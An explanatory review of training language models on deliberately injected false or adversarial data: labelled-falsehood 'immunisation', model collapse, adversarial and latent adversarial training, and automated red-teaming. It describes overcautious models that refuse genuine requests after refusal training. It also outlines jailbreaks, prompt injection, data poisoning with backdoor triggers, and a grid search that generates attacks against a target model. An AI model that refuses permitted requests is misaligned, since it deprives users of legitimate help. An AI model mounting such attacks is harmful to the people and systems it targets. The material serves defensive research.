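# Training Language Models on Deliberately Injected Synthetic Data to Make Them Robust

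## What the proposal says and what it is meant to protect against

Language models learn from text, and some of that text is false, corrupted or hostile. Developers usually try to filter such material out, but some researchers propose deliberately adding a small amount of it to the training data so that the model later withstands similar material. The added examples are often synthetic, meaning that a program or another model produced them. Injection is the deliberate addition of chosen examples in a known proportion, whereas contamination occurs when such text enters a training set unnoticed. The dose is the injected examples' share of the training data, measured either in examples or in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The two measures can differ a good deal when the injected examples are short.

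Researchers disagree about whether the bad examples need to be marked as bad, and about whether the protection extends to attacks that were not included in training. They also disagree about whether a model trained on bad data early will resist bad training data later.

### How a language model learns from text

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict each token from the tokens before it in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, selected dataset, such as questions with good answers, to fit it to a task or a way of behaving.

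The usual measure of error is next-token loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss at "Paris" is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training on "The capital of France is Lyon" would shift the parameters towards predicting "Lyon" in exactly the same way.

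### Two diseases, one vaccine metaphor

Two groups have used the language of vaccination for quite different problems. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunisation" against misinformation. They fine-tune a model on false claims that are explicitly labelled and paired with a correction, and these make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning tokens. They consider the label essential because "immunization becomes poison" without it.

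Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, address a different problem: model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Most of the remedies they review depend on keeping enough real data in the training set, and they object that good human-written data is scarce and expensive. In their closing remarks on future research, they therefore suggest two additions. Adversarial training (training a model to behave correctly on inputs built to make it fail) "may help preserve distributional robustness", by which they seem to mean keeping the model close to the full range of real data. They also suggest that "digital vaccines" might activate a defence mechanism that protects a model from unreliable, machine-made samples.

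The review tests neither idea, and it does not specify what a digital vaccine would contain, at what dose, or at which stage of training a developer would give it. The suggestion is only a few sentences long and is reasonable for a future-work section. But a successful experiment with labelled falsehoods would not confirm it, because the two proposals have very little in common beyond the vaccine metaphor.

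### Three harms

Someone attacking a finished model controls only what the model reads and does not change its parameters. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in a web page or an email that the model will process. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such threats, places both attacks at deployment, when people are already using the model.

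Bad training data does its damage earlier, by changing the model's parameters. The data may be noisy or false by accident, or an attacker may plant it, which is called data poisoning. According to the survey, poisoning happens mainly during pretraining and fine-tuning. The attacker may want to degrade the model generally or to do something much narrower, such as install a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger phrase appears. Chen and colleagues mention attacks on medical language models that needed only 0.001% of the training tokens.

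Model collapse also works through training data, but it requires neither an attacker nor false statements in the data. Xie and Hu write that a poisoner designs samples strategically, whereas collapse generally comes from a drift in the data as models retrain on model output and rarer patterns become less common. They add that poisoning affects both classifiers and generative models, while collapse is mainly a problem for models that generate training data for their successors.

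Because of these differences, anyone who applies a result from one of these settings to another has to explain the mechanism that connects them. A model that refuses every hostile prompt today can still acquire a backdoor in the next round of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning will change the parameters its refusals depend on. Researchers also measure these problems differently. For attacks on a finished model, they report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the response the attacker wanted. For bad training data, they compare models trained with and without it. Collapse shows up only over several generations, as falling variety and worse performance on rare cases.

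### Adversarial training, from images to text

The most developed method of training on bad inputs comes from image recognition, where early experiments gave reason to doubt that mere exposure to such inputs is enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a way to make images that a network gets wrong, and it takes little compute. For each pixel, they computed whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the network's loss, then shifted it by a small fixed amount in that direction. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

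They then trained such a network on clean and altered images with equal weight, always with the correct label, and recomputed the alterations as the network changed. Its error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise in place of the computed alterations. One kind of noise left the error rate at 86.2% and another at 90.4%, so training on noisy images gave almost no protection. Across an image's many pixels, small random changes mostly cancel out along the one direction that increases the network's error, while computed changes push along that direction at every pixel. The training images therefore had to be ones that the current network was likely to misclassify, as well as being correctly labeled.

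Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the general form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters so that even this worst case has a low loss. In practice, the search takes several small steps along the gradient and stays within S. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of worst-case problem back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

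A low value of this objective guarantees that no change within S does much damage, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. A low value can also be hard to reach. Against the strongest attacks in the paper's tests, the best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but the network for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time.

Text raised a difficulty because a word such as "good" cannot be changed by one per cent. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, instead altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Because an altered embedding corresponds to no word that an attacker could type, they said the method was not meant as a defence and proposed it only as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely.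 On a standard set of film reviews, one version cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also ran controls with random noise, and every adversarial version beat every noisy one. They called the belief that adversarial training amounts to training on noisy examples a "common misconception".

With chat models the target changed as well. An image classifier should give the same label before and after the attack. A chat model under attack should avoid harmful output whatever prompt happens to elicit it, and this is how Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the goal. Their adversarial loss has two parts:

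log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

Each term is the log-probability of an answer given the altered prompt (the vertical bar means "given"). The attack searches for a δ that makes the difference between the terms large. Training then reduces this difference, which pushes the model away from the harmful answer and towards the refusal. The δ is again a change to embeddings, a method that Miyato and colleagues had thought useless for defence. A further term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to what it was before, because otherwise the model could easily meet the training objective by refusing everything.

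It is hard to see how this objective, as it stands, would apply to model collapse. The formula requires an input that somebody alters and a right answer for the altered input. In collapse, nobody alters an input, and the problem lies in the overall spread of the training text. Perhaps one could define S as a set of ways a training corpus might drift. Xie and Hu do not attempt this, and until someone does, the successes of adversarial training against attacks are weak support for using it against collapse.

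### One false sentence, three uses

The sentence "Antibiotics cure influenza" is false because influenza is viral and antibiotics act on bacteria. A developer can include the sentence in training in at least three ways, and the model learns something different from each.

The simplest use of an injected falsehood is to leave it as plain text for the model to predict. Suppose that after "Antibiotics cure" the model gives "influenza" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that word is 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.30. It keeps falling as the model gets better at completing the falsehood, so this use rewards the model for repeating it.

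Model immunisation presents a false statement as a claim labelled false. The model reads something like "Claim: antibiotics cure influenza. This claim is false" and has to produce the correction, which is that influenza is viral and antibiotics do not act on viruses. The loss falls as the correction becomes more probable. The false sentence is still in the training data, but as input that the model learns to respond to.

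In adversarial training, the sentence becomes part of a prompt. A user writes that antibiotics cure influenza and asks for a leaflet urging patients to demand them. The target is a safe answer, perhaps a refusal or a leaflet with the facts corrected. If the developer uses a loss like the one in Hu and colleagues, training also lowers the probability of the leaflet the user wanted. The prompt doesn't need a label, because the model learns that something is wrong with the request from the answer the developer paired with it.

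In the notation p(y | x), the probability of output y given input x, the false sentence is part of y when it appears as plain text, so the model learns to produce it. When the sentence is labelled as a claim or included in a prompt, it is part of x, and y is a good response to it.

The developer has to compute the loss on the response alone. If the loss also covers the tokens of the false claim, training teaches the model, to some extent, to write the claim as well as to correct it, though only in the setting where the claim appeared.

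### What unmarked synthetic text teaches

The plain-text case has an exact answer under ideal conditions. Suppose that a share λ of the training text is synthetic and that nothing marks it as such. Fix a context, such as the words "Antibiotics cure", and assume for the moment that real and synthetic documents contain it equally often. The next word in the training data then follows the mixture

M = (1 − λ) P_real + λ P_synthetic

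where P_real and P_synthetic are the probabilities of each next word in the two kinds of text. A model that predicts with probabilities Q has the expected loss −Σ M(y) log Q(y), a sum over all possible next words y. This sum splits into two parts. One is the entropy of M, which no choice of Q can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between M and Q, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when Q equals M. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture, falsehoods included.

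Simply training a model on synthetic text teaches it to imitate that text, in proportion to the text's share of the training data, λ. Suppose "influenza" follows "Antibiotics cure" 1% of the time in real text and 60% of the time in the synthetic text, and λ is 5%. The best prediction is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%, so the model is roughly four times as likely to complete the false sentence as it would be without the synthetic text.

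Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They wanted to predict how a model would perform on a blend of sources without training one on every possible blend. For any number of sources, the loss-minimising model is a weighted combination of the best models for each source. Each source's weight is proportional to its share of the data multiplied by how often it contains the preceding text. A small share of synthetic data can therefore have a large effect after phrases that are more common in it than in the real data. If the synthetic documents contain "Antibiotics cure" ten times as often as the real ones do, their weight after those words rises from 5% to about 34%, and the probability of "influenza" rises to about 21%.

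The same dependence explains what a visible mark could achieve. Suppose every injected falsehood follows the words "The next claim is false:", and these words occur nowhere else. The synthetic source then has all the weight after those words and none elsewhere, so an ideal learner would reproduce the falsehoods only after the label and predict from real text everywhere else. A real network might not, because it uses the same parameters in every context, and what it learns in one can affect its predictions in another. Experiments are needed to find out whether the label prevents this.

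The digital vaccine may not protect a model if a later developer trains it on unmarked synthetic text. The minimum of the loss does not depend on where training starts, so the mixture that minimises it is the same for a vaccinated model as for an unvaccinated one. Earlier exposure could still help if it made the model move more slowly towards that mixture, since training in practice stops before getting there, or if the model helped to filter the new data. Each of these effects would need its own evidence.

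Imitating synthetic text can be harmless or even useful. If the synthetic text had the same distribution as real text, the mixture would also have that distribution. Even synthetic text that differs from real text can help when real text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of real web text. Adding machine-written rephrasings lowered its loss on real text from 3.55 to 3.41, about what 1.48 times as much real data would have achieved. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) provides a possible explanation for such gains. It analyses the same kind of weighted loss, (1 − λ) on real examples and λ on synthetic ones, and treats the synthetic part as a regulariser. A small real sample represents P_real poorly, and a model that fits it too closely learns its chance patterns. Training on plausible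 rephrasings can correct for that, but training on "Antibiotics cure influenza" still pulls the model towards a falsehood.

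## The view that small labelled doses of false data immunise a model

Filtering false claims out of the training data doesn't teach a model to reject them when a user brings them up. Raza and colleagues base much of their case for model immunisation on this point. New false claims also appear faster than anyone can list them, so a filter will always miss some.

They also argue that falsehoods resemble one another, and list six recurring patterns, including vague attribution ("Some experts believe"), questions that assume a false premise ("When did the government admit the cover-up?") and citations of studies that don't exist. Deleting one false claim from the training data doesn't remove these patterns, because many other texts contain them. If a model can learn the patterns well enough to reproduce them, perhaps it can also learn to treat them as warning signs. A few thousand examples might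 then protect it against falsehoods that nobody has written yet.

There is good independent evidence that knowing a fact and rejecting its denial are different abilities. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models for a letter warning people about new side effects of a brand-name drug and urging them to take the generic version instead, although the two are the same drug. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet three GPT models wrote the letter in all 50 cases. More true facts about drugs would probably not have helped, but examples of refusing such requests might have.

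The harm here comes from false claims that reach a finished model. Other researchers use "immunisation" to mean defences against later harmful fine-tuning, which Raza and colleagues do not test.

### Where the vaccine analogy holds and where it fails

The idea comes from research on people. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weak dose of a persuasive argument could prepare someone to resist a stronger one. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) explains that an inoculation message consists of a threat, which warns people that a persuasive attack is coming, and a refutation, which they receive in advance.

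Psychologists have since used the method against online misinformation, under the name "prebunking". *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos with weakened examples of manipulation techniques. The paper also cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found "umbrella protection", or resistance to arguments that the treatment never mentioned. Raza and colleagues hope for the same effect in models.

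Researchers have long argued over what inoculated people learn. They might get better at telling true from false (discrimination), or they might just call more things false (response bias). Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Early re-analyses of inoculation games pointed to response bias. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, presents this as a direct rebuttal and quotes their conclusion that the improvement came "without inducing response bias". Pooled analyses of prebunking still disagree, though, and the same doubt applies to models, which might also just learn to call more things false.

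The vaccine analogy fits the outline of the method fairly well. The developer exposes the model to a limited amount of harmful material under controlled conditions, hopes the model will learn to resist related material too, and gives boosters as new falsehoods appear.

This view gets the mechanism wrong. A vaccine contains a weakened pathogen or a part of one, and the immune system makes its own antibodies. In model immunisation, the false claim is not weakened, and the developer writes the response the model learns. A network has no prior tendency to attack falsehoods, so the same procedure with different target answers would teach it to endorse them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning on synthetic documents often implants genuine belief in the claims they contain.

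McGuire's threat, a warning that can motivate a person to think up counterarguments, also has no obvious counterpart in training, where an example only changes the model's parameters. The work on malicious intent stays closer to McGuire's method by putting both parts into the prompt, first a warning that the text may hide malicious intent and then a machine-written analysis of that intent.

### Dose, labelling, quarantine and diversity

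Raza and colleagues ask the developer to make four design choices, starting with the dose. A dose that is too small has no measurable effect, and one that is too large may teach the model to produce misinformation. They suggest 5–10% and expect the best dose to vary with the model's size, the subject and the variety of the claims.

They pair the labels with a training objective that, as they describe it, penalises the model for endorsing the claim. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no separate penalty of this kind. It raises the probability of the correction, and an endorsement becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The adversarial loss that Hu and colleagues use, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

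Under quarantine, the developer stores the falsehoods apart from ordinary data and records where each one came from, who checked it and how it was used in training. This keeps anyone from later mistaking the falsehoods for facts, and it lets outsiders tell immunisation from covert poisoning. But quarantine applies only to files. Once training starts, the false and true claims change the same parameters, and the model can tell them apart only by the labels and target answers.

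Diversity means covering many subjects, languages and patterns of misinformation. Raza and colleagues write that a corpus of health misinformation alone "will not immunize against political falsehoods".

The pipeline starts with false claims from fact-checkers, debunking databases and collections of known hoaxes, plus synthetic falsehoods to fill gaps. Reviewers check, label and correct every claim while it is quarantined from other training data. The developer then mixes the claims with ordinary data throughout fine-tuning, tests the trained model on familiar and unfamiliar falsehoods, and watches after release for new ones that require a booster dose.

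In a small case study, Raza and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 false statements, and one example shows the intended effect. When asked whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, the original model answered that "some people worry about that, but evidence is limited". The immunised model answered no and called the idea a debunked conspiracy theory.

### Results on four models

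For the main experiments, Raza and colleagues took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then fine-tuned four open-weight chat models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Training each model took about two hours on one graphics processor.

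Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The average rejection rate on 200 false claims held out of training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. With 200 claims, the margin of error on a single rate is about six or seven points, so a gain of 30 is far too large to be chance. Three of the four models each rejected exactly 63 more claims, which is an odd coincidence and another reason to want a replication. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

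Raza and colleagues also varied the dose for Mistral-7B:

| Dose | TruthfulQA (%) | False claims rejected (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

A 5% dose gives most of the benefit. Doubling the dose to 10% adds nine rejected claims out of 200, and doubling it again to 20% adds three. Chance could easily produce either difference. At 20%, the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the original model's. So the table supports a dose of around 5–10%, though only for one model.

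It is less clear what the percentages measure. Raza and colleagues define the dose in tokens, but 1,611 claims out of 32,220 examples is exactly 5.0% by count. The share in tokens could be well below or above that. Suppose a claim and its correction take 60 tokens together. If each truthful pair includes the passage that the question is about, for a total of perhaps 170 tokens, the dose is under 2% of tokens. If it contains only a question and a short answer, at about 20 tokens, the dose is nearly 14%. Someone who followed the recommendation in tokens could therefore end up with a very different mixture from the one in the experiment. (An appendix also puts the corpus at 1,847 claims instead of 1,611, and the 200 held-out claims do not quite account for the difference.)

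To reach the 20% dose in the table with the same 1,611 claims, a developer has to repeat claims or cut the truthful pairs to 6,444. Either change could affect the scores by itself.

In a separate experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone. It then rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 61.8% of political ones and 68.5% of scientific ones. They read this as partial transfer, and if it is, their categorical statement about diversity was too strong. But they don't report the model's score on each subject before training. Training on health claims added about 16 points on political claims if the original model rejected about 46% of them, the four models' average across all subjects, but only about 2 points if it already rejected 60%.

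### Does the model recognise falsehoods or reject everything?

Raza and colleagues report no test with true claims. A model that called every statement false would score 100% on their rejection test, so the test cannot measure whether the model has learned to tell true claims from false ones.

The training data make this worry serious. Every claim in the immunisation set is false, and every target answer rejects or corrects it. The truthful examples are questions with answers, so they look quite different from claims. A model could fit all of these data perfectly by learning to contradict anything that looks like a claim. Raza and colleagues say they are training "response behavior rather than true–false classification".

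A little signal detection theory shows how much of the gain such a habit could explain. Suppose that a model gives each claim a suspicion score and rejects every claim above some threshold. The scores of true and false claims follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the distance between the curves measures discrimination. If the original models rejected 45.8% of false claims and, to pick a figure for illustration, 10% of true ones, the distance is

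z(0.458) − z(0.10) = −0.105 + 1.282 ≈ 1.18

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Now leave the curves where they are and lower the threshold until the model rejects 76% of false claims. It will then reject about 32% of true claims. The whole improvement in the rejection rate is thus compatible with no improvement in discrimination, at the price of three times as many true claims rejected.

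The other benchmarks are some evidence against this reading. A model that contradicted everything would do badly on MMLU, and the immunised models did not. However, MMLU is multiple choice, which is a different task from responding to a claim. TruthfulQA is closer to that task, but its questions are built around misconceptions, so a greater tendency to reject claims will often raise scores there too.

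A second gap is that the false claims may not have caused the improvement. The corrections contain true information and are written in the sceptical tone of a fact-checker, and either could raise the scores without any exposure to falsehoods. One could test this by training a model on the same corrections as answers to neutral questions, such as "What do antibiotics act on?", with the false claims left out. Raza and colleagues report no such control, so although training on false claims and corrections together improved scores on their tests, the improvement can't be attributed to the false claims.

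Falsehoods may also lack a recognisable style. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that Mount Sinai researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. Most kinds of fallacious rhetoric made the models *less* likely to accept a false claim, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments increased acceptance in the pooled results. The models were especially vulnerable to fabrications in ordinary clinical prose, such as a false recommendation inside a real hospital discharge note. Such a recommendation may have no suspicious pattern, so a model has to use its medical knowledge to reject it.

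Raza and colleagues concede much of this. They call their argument primarily conceptual and acknowledge using small models and limited collections of claims. They accept that the method depends on generalisation, since no collection can cover every falsehood, and they want future evaluations to test it across subjects, languages and time. They also name over-refusal as a risk. A model trained too heavily on health misinformation, for example, might refuse to discuss vaccines even for teaching. They admit that people sometimes disagree about what counts as misinformation, and that fact-checkers cover few languages well. This is a fair account of the proposal's state, but they did not measure over-refusal.

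### Experiments that also test true material

Chen, Gao and colleagues did measure this, on a small scale. They fine-tuned two models on 300 of their illogical drug requests, each with a rejection as the target. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The effect was similar for unrelated subjects, such as writers and their pseudonyms. This transfer is much stronger than Raza and colleagues found, but all the tests involved the same logical error of treating two names for one thing as two things.

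Chen, Gao and colleagues then tried 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama-3-8B with 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance and note that the models explained their refusals, but both models refused more often than before training. Twenty requests are too few to give precise rates, but more refusals are what one would expect from training on rejections alone.

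*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained only to resist wrong arguments, only to accept right ones, or to do both. Models trained only to resist did better against wrong arguments but lost the ability to accept correct ones. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent test of immunisation, and it uses a mixture of this kind. The researchers took two models that can take actions such as making payments and fine-tuned them on 249 false notices, with refusals as targets, and 249 genuine notices, with the correct actions as targets. Control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers then tested all the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine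 requests. In half the tests, they first asked the model to rate how credible the notice was.

| Model and test | Attacks obeyed, untrained (%) | Attacks obeyed, control (%) | Attacks obeyed, trained on false notices (%) | Genuine requests completed after that training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.3 |
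| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

These models learned to resist attacks without refusing requests indiscriminately. When asked to rate notices first, the trained Llama model obeyed about a quarter of the attacks and still completed nearly all the genuine requests. Training reduced Gemma's completion of genuine requests more, from the control version's 99.3% in the same test. Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker, and for Llama it varied so much between training runs that the difference from the control could have been zero.

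Training on harmless examples alone raised the share of attacks Llama obeyed from 77.5% to 97.2%. Fine-tuning on SQuAD might also have changed how Raza and colleagues' models respond to false claims, in either direction, so a model that was not fine-tuned is a poor baseline for judging what the falsehoods contributed.

The success of Kanaan and colleagues supports training on falsehoods paired with the right responses. It gives weaker support for a small dose, because false notices made up half of their training examples. They also trained for refusals instead of corrections, and their training and test tasks used the same set of tools.

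They also compared a plain warning in the prompt with two "prebunks", which added misleading examples and refutations to the warning. The warning reduced harmful actions in four of five models, and neither prebunk did better in any of them. In McGuire's terms, the threat helped and the weakened dose added nothing, at least in prompts, which don't change the model's parameters. The warning cut harmful actions by Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

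A model may also learn to say that a claim is false and still act on it. Without any defence, the five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

Many developers of misinformation detectors take a rival approach to labelled falsehoods and fine-tune models to judge whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) surveys this approach. A detector trained on both true and false claims has to tell them apart, so judging every claim false would raise its training loss.

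Sander van der Linden, one of the psychologists behind prebunking, and Yara Kyrychenko have proposed something closer to the opposite of Raza and colleagues' method. HealthExec reports that they would fine-tune a model to *produce* false health claims, under a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to write misinformation. Only that prompt would mark the claims as false. They expect the model to be more truthful later, when the prompt asks it to be helpful instead.

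## The view that models should train on machine-generated attacks

Raza and colleagues take most of their false claims from fact-checkers, so their training set can only be as large and varied as what people have already collected. Researchers who defend models against jailbreaks and prompt injections face the same limit. They rely on red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and red-teaming by hand is slow. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that the resulting collections of attacks are so small that a model soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

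Several research groups propose having one model generate attacks and training the defending model on them. This is cheap, and the generator can produce new attacks whenever the defender improves. It can also target a particular model, which seems to matter a good deal. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) generated prompts against Mistral 7B, and 96% of them worked on that model but only 1% worked on Llama 2. Prompts generated against Llama 2 itself worked on it 95% of the time. Training Llama 2 on the Mistral attacks would mostly have used requests it already refused. Goodfellow and colleagues' image networks similarly had almost nothing to learn from random noise.

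Varied attacks are hard to generate because a generator rewarded only for successful attacks gains nothing by finding a second trick once it has one that works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods usually produced diverse attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. They had a model generate a varied set of attack goals in a separate step before generating the attacks.

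### Filling a grid with attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues designed their search to produce varied attacks. Their method keeps a grid of 100 cells, with ten kinds of harm (such as fraud) along one side and ten styles of attack (such as role play) along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

At each step, the program picks a random prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A "mutator" model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's kind of harm and then its style. The program discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a "judge" model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer. An attack that works for one kind of harm can therefore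 become the starting point for another, and versions of the search without this reuse did worse.

After 2,000 steps against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew an unsafe answer. Without the check on wording, 99% did, but the prompts were far more alike. Beutel and colleagues describe this trade-off between success and variety. Samvelyan and colleagues accepted slightly fewer successful attacks to get a more useful training set.

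They then filled 15 grids, which gave 1,500 prompts, and used 12 grids for training and three for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the 1,200 training prompts, and they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these examples alone.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before training (%) | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three test grids, GPT-4 as judge | 92 | 0.3 |
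| The same prompts, Llama Guard as judge | 95 | 0.7 |
| PAIR, a different automated attack method | 14 | 0 |
| A new grid search against the trained model | 92 | 39 |

Llama 2 and these rates are long out of date, but the gap between 0.3% and 39% still matters. The test grids came from the same search against the same untrained model as the training grids, so a low score on them shows only that the model learned to refuse familiar kinds of prompts. The new search could adapt to the trained model, and it still filled more than a third of the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and training to lower the rate, but left that to future work.

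The model's general ability hardly changed. Its MMLU score, for example, fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its helpfulness score also fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to fine-tuning only on attacks, and they suggested mixing in ordinary requests. None of these tests included harmless requests that look like attacks, which a model trained only to refuse would be most likely to get wrong.

### Attacking the model's internal numbers

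Classical adversarial training needs new attacks at every training step, and searching over words to find them is too slow. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* and similar papers usually give this slowness as the reason for working on something other than words. Gradients cannot guide the search directly because, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, they cannot pass through tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens.

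In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux (2024) computes the attack on the embeddings instead, which takes orders of magnitude less computation. At each training step, the program shifts the embeddings of a harmful request, within a limit, to bring out harmful behaviour, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model behaves safely despite the shift.

One loss for this purpose is the adversarial loss of Hu and colleagues, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer as well as raising that of the refusal. It may look as if the refusal term would be enough, since the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. But the log-probability of a whole answer y, given a request x and a shift δ, is a sum over the answer's tokens:

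log p(y | x + δ) = Σ log p(yₜ | x + δ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A loss with only the refusal term trains the model on contexts where its answer so far is part of a refusal. It does not directly train the model for cases where an attack has already made it begin a harmful answer. The harmful-answer term covers these cases by lowering the probability of each later token given the harmful words before it.

The harmful-answer term has no lower bound. Once the log-probability of a long harmful answer has fallen to −400, the model will practically never produce it, yet pushing the figure to −800 still improves the loss, so training keeps changing the parameters for no benefit. To limit these changes, Xhonneux adds a second loss on ordinary, useful data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called CAPO, which builds on a preference-training method (IPO)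 that aims for a set margin between the good answer and the bad one instead of the widest possible margin.

Xhonneux tested the approach on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models became much more robust to three standard attack methods that work in actual text, even though training had not used them, and the models stayed useful.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. The program perturbs a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next:

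h′ = h + λ ε / ‖ε‖

Here h is the hidden state, ε is the direction in which the attack moves it, and λ sets how far it moves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that in most versions ε is chosen to produce one prewritten harmful answer. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful answer, including role play, code and replies in other languages, so the model trains against too narrow a range of failures. This is the variety problem again, but in the model's answers rather than the wording of the attacks.

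Their alternative searches for several directions at once, without a prewritten answer, and measures the average shift that each direction causes in a later layer. The shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions). For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Maximising it therefore favours shifts that are large and different from each other.

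Training then raises the probability of a refusal under each of these directions. For harmless requests, it applies the same perturbations but keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. This is sensible, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse whenever its hidden state was disturbed. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a substantial gain in robustness to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. The loss has no term that lowers the probability of a harmful answer, so such a term is evidently optional, though it may help.

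Nobody can type a perturbed embedding, so Miyato and colleagues did not offer theirs as a defence. Training on such embeddings still helps, partly because replacing one word with another also moves an embedding, so a wide enough range of perturbations includes some real substitutions. But a jailbreak usually rewrites or adds many words, and it is less obvious why training on small shifts should help against one.

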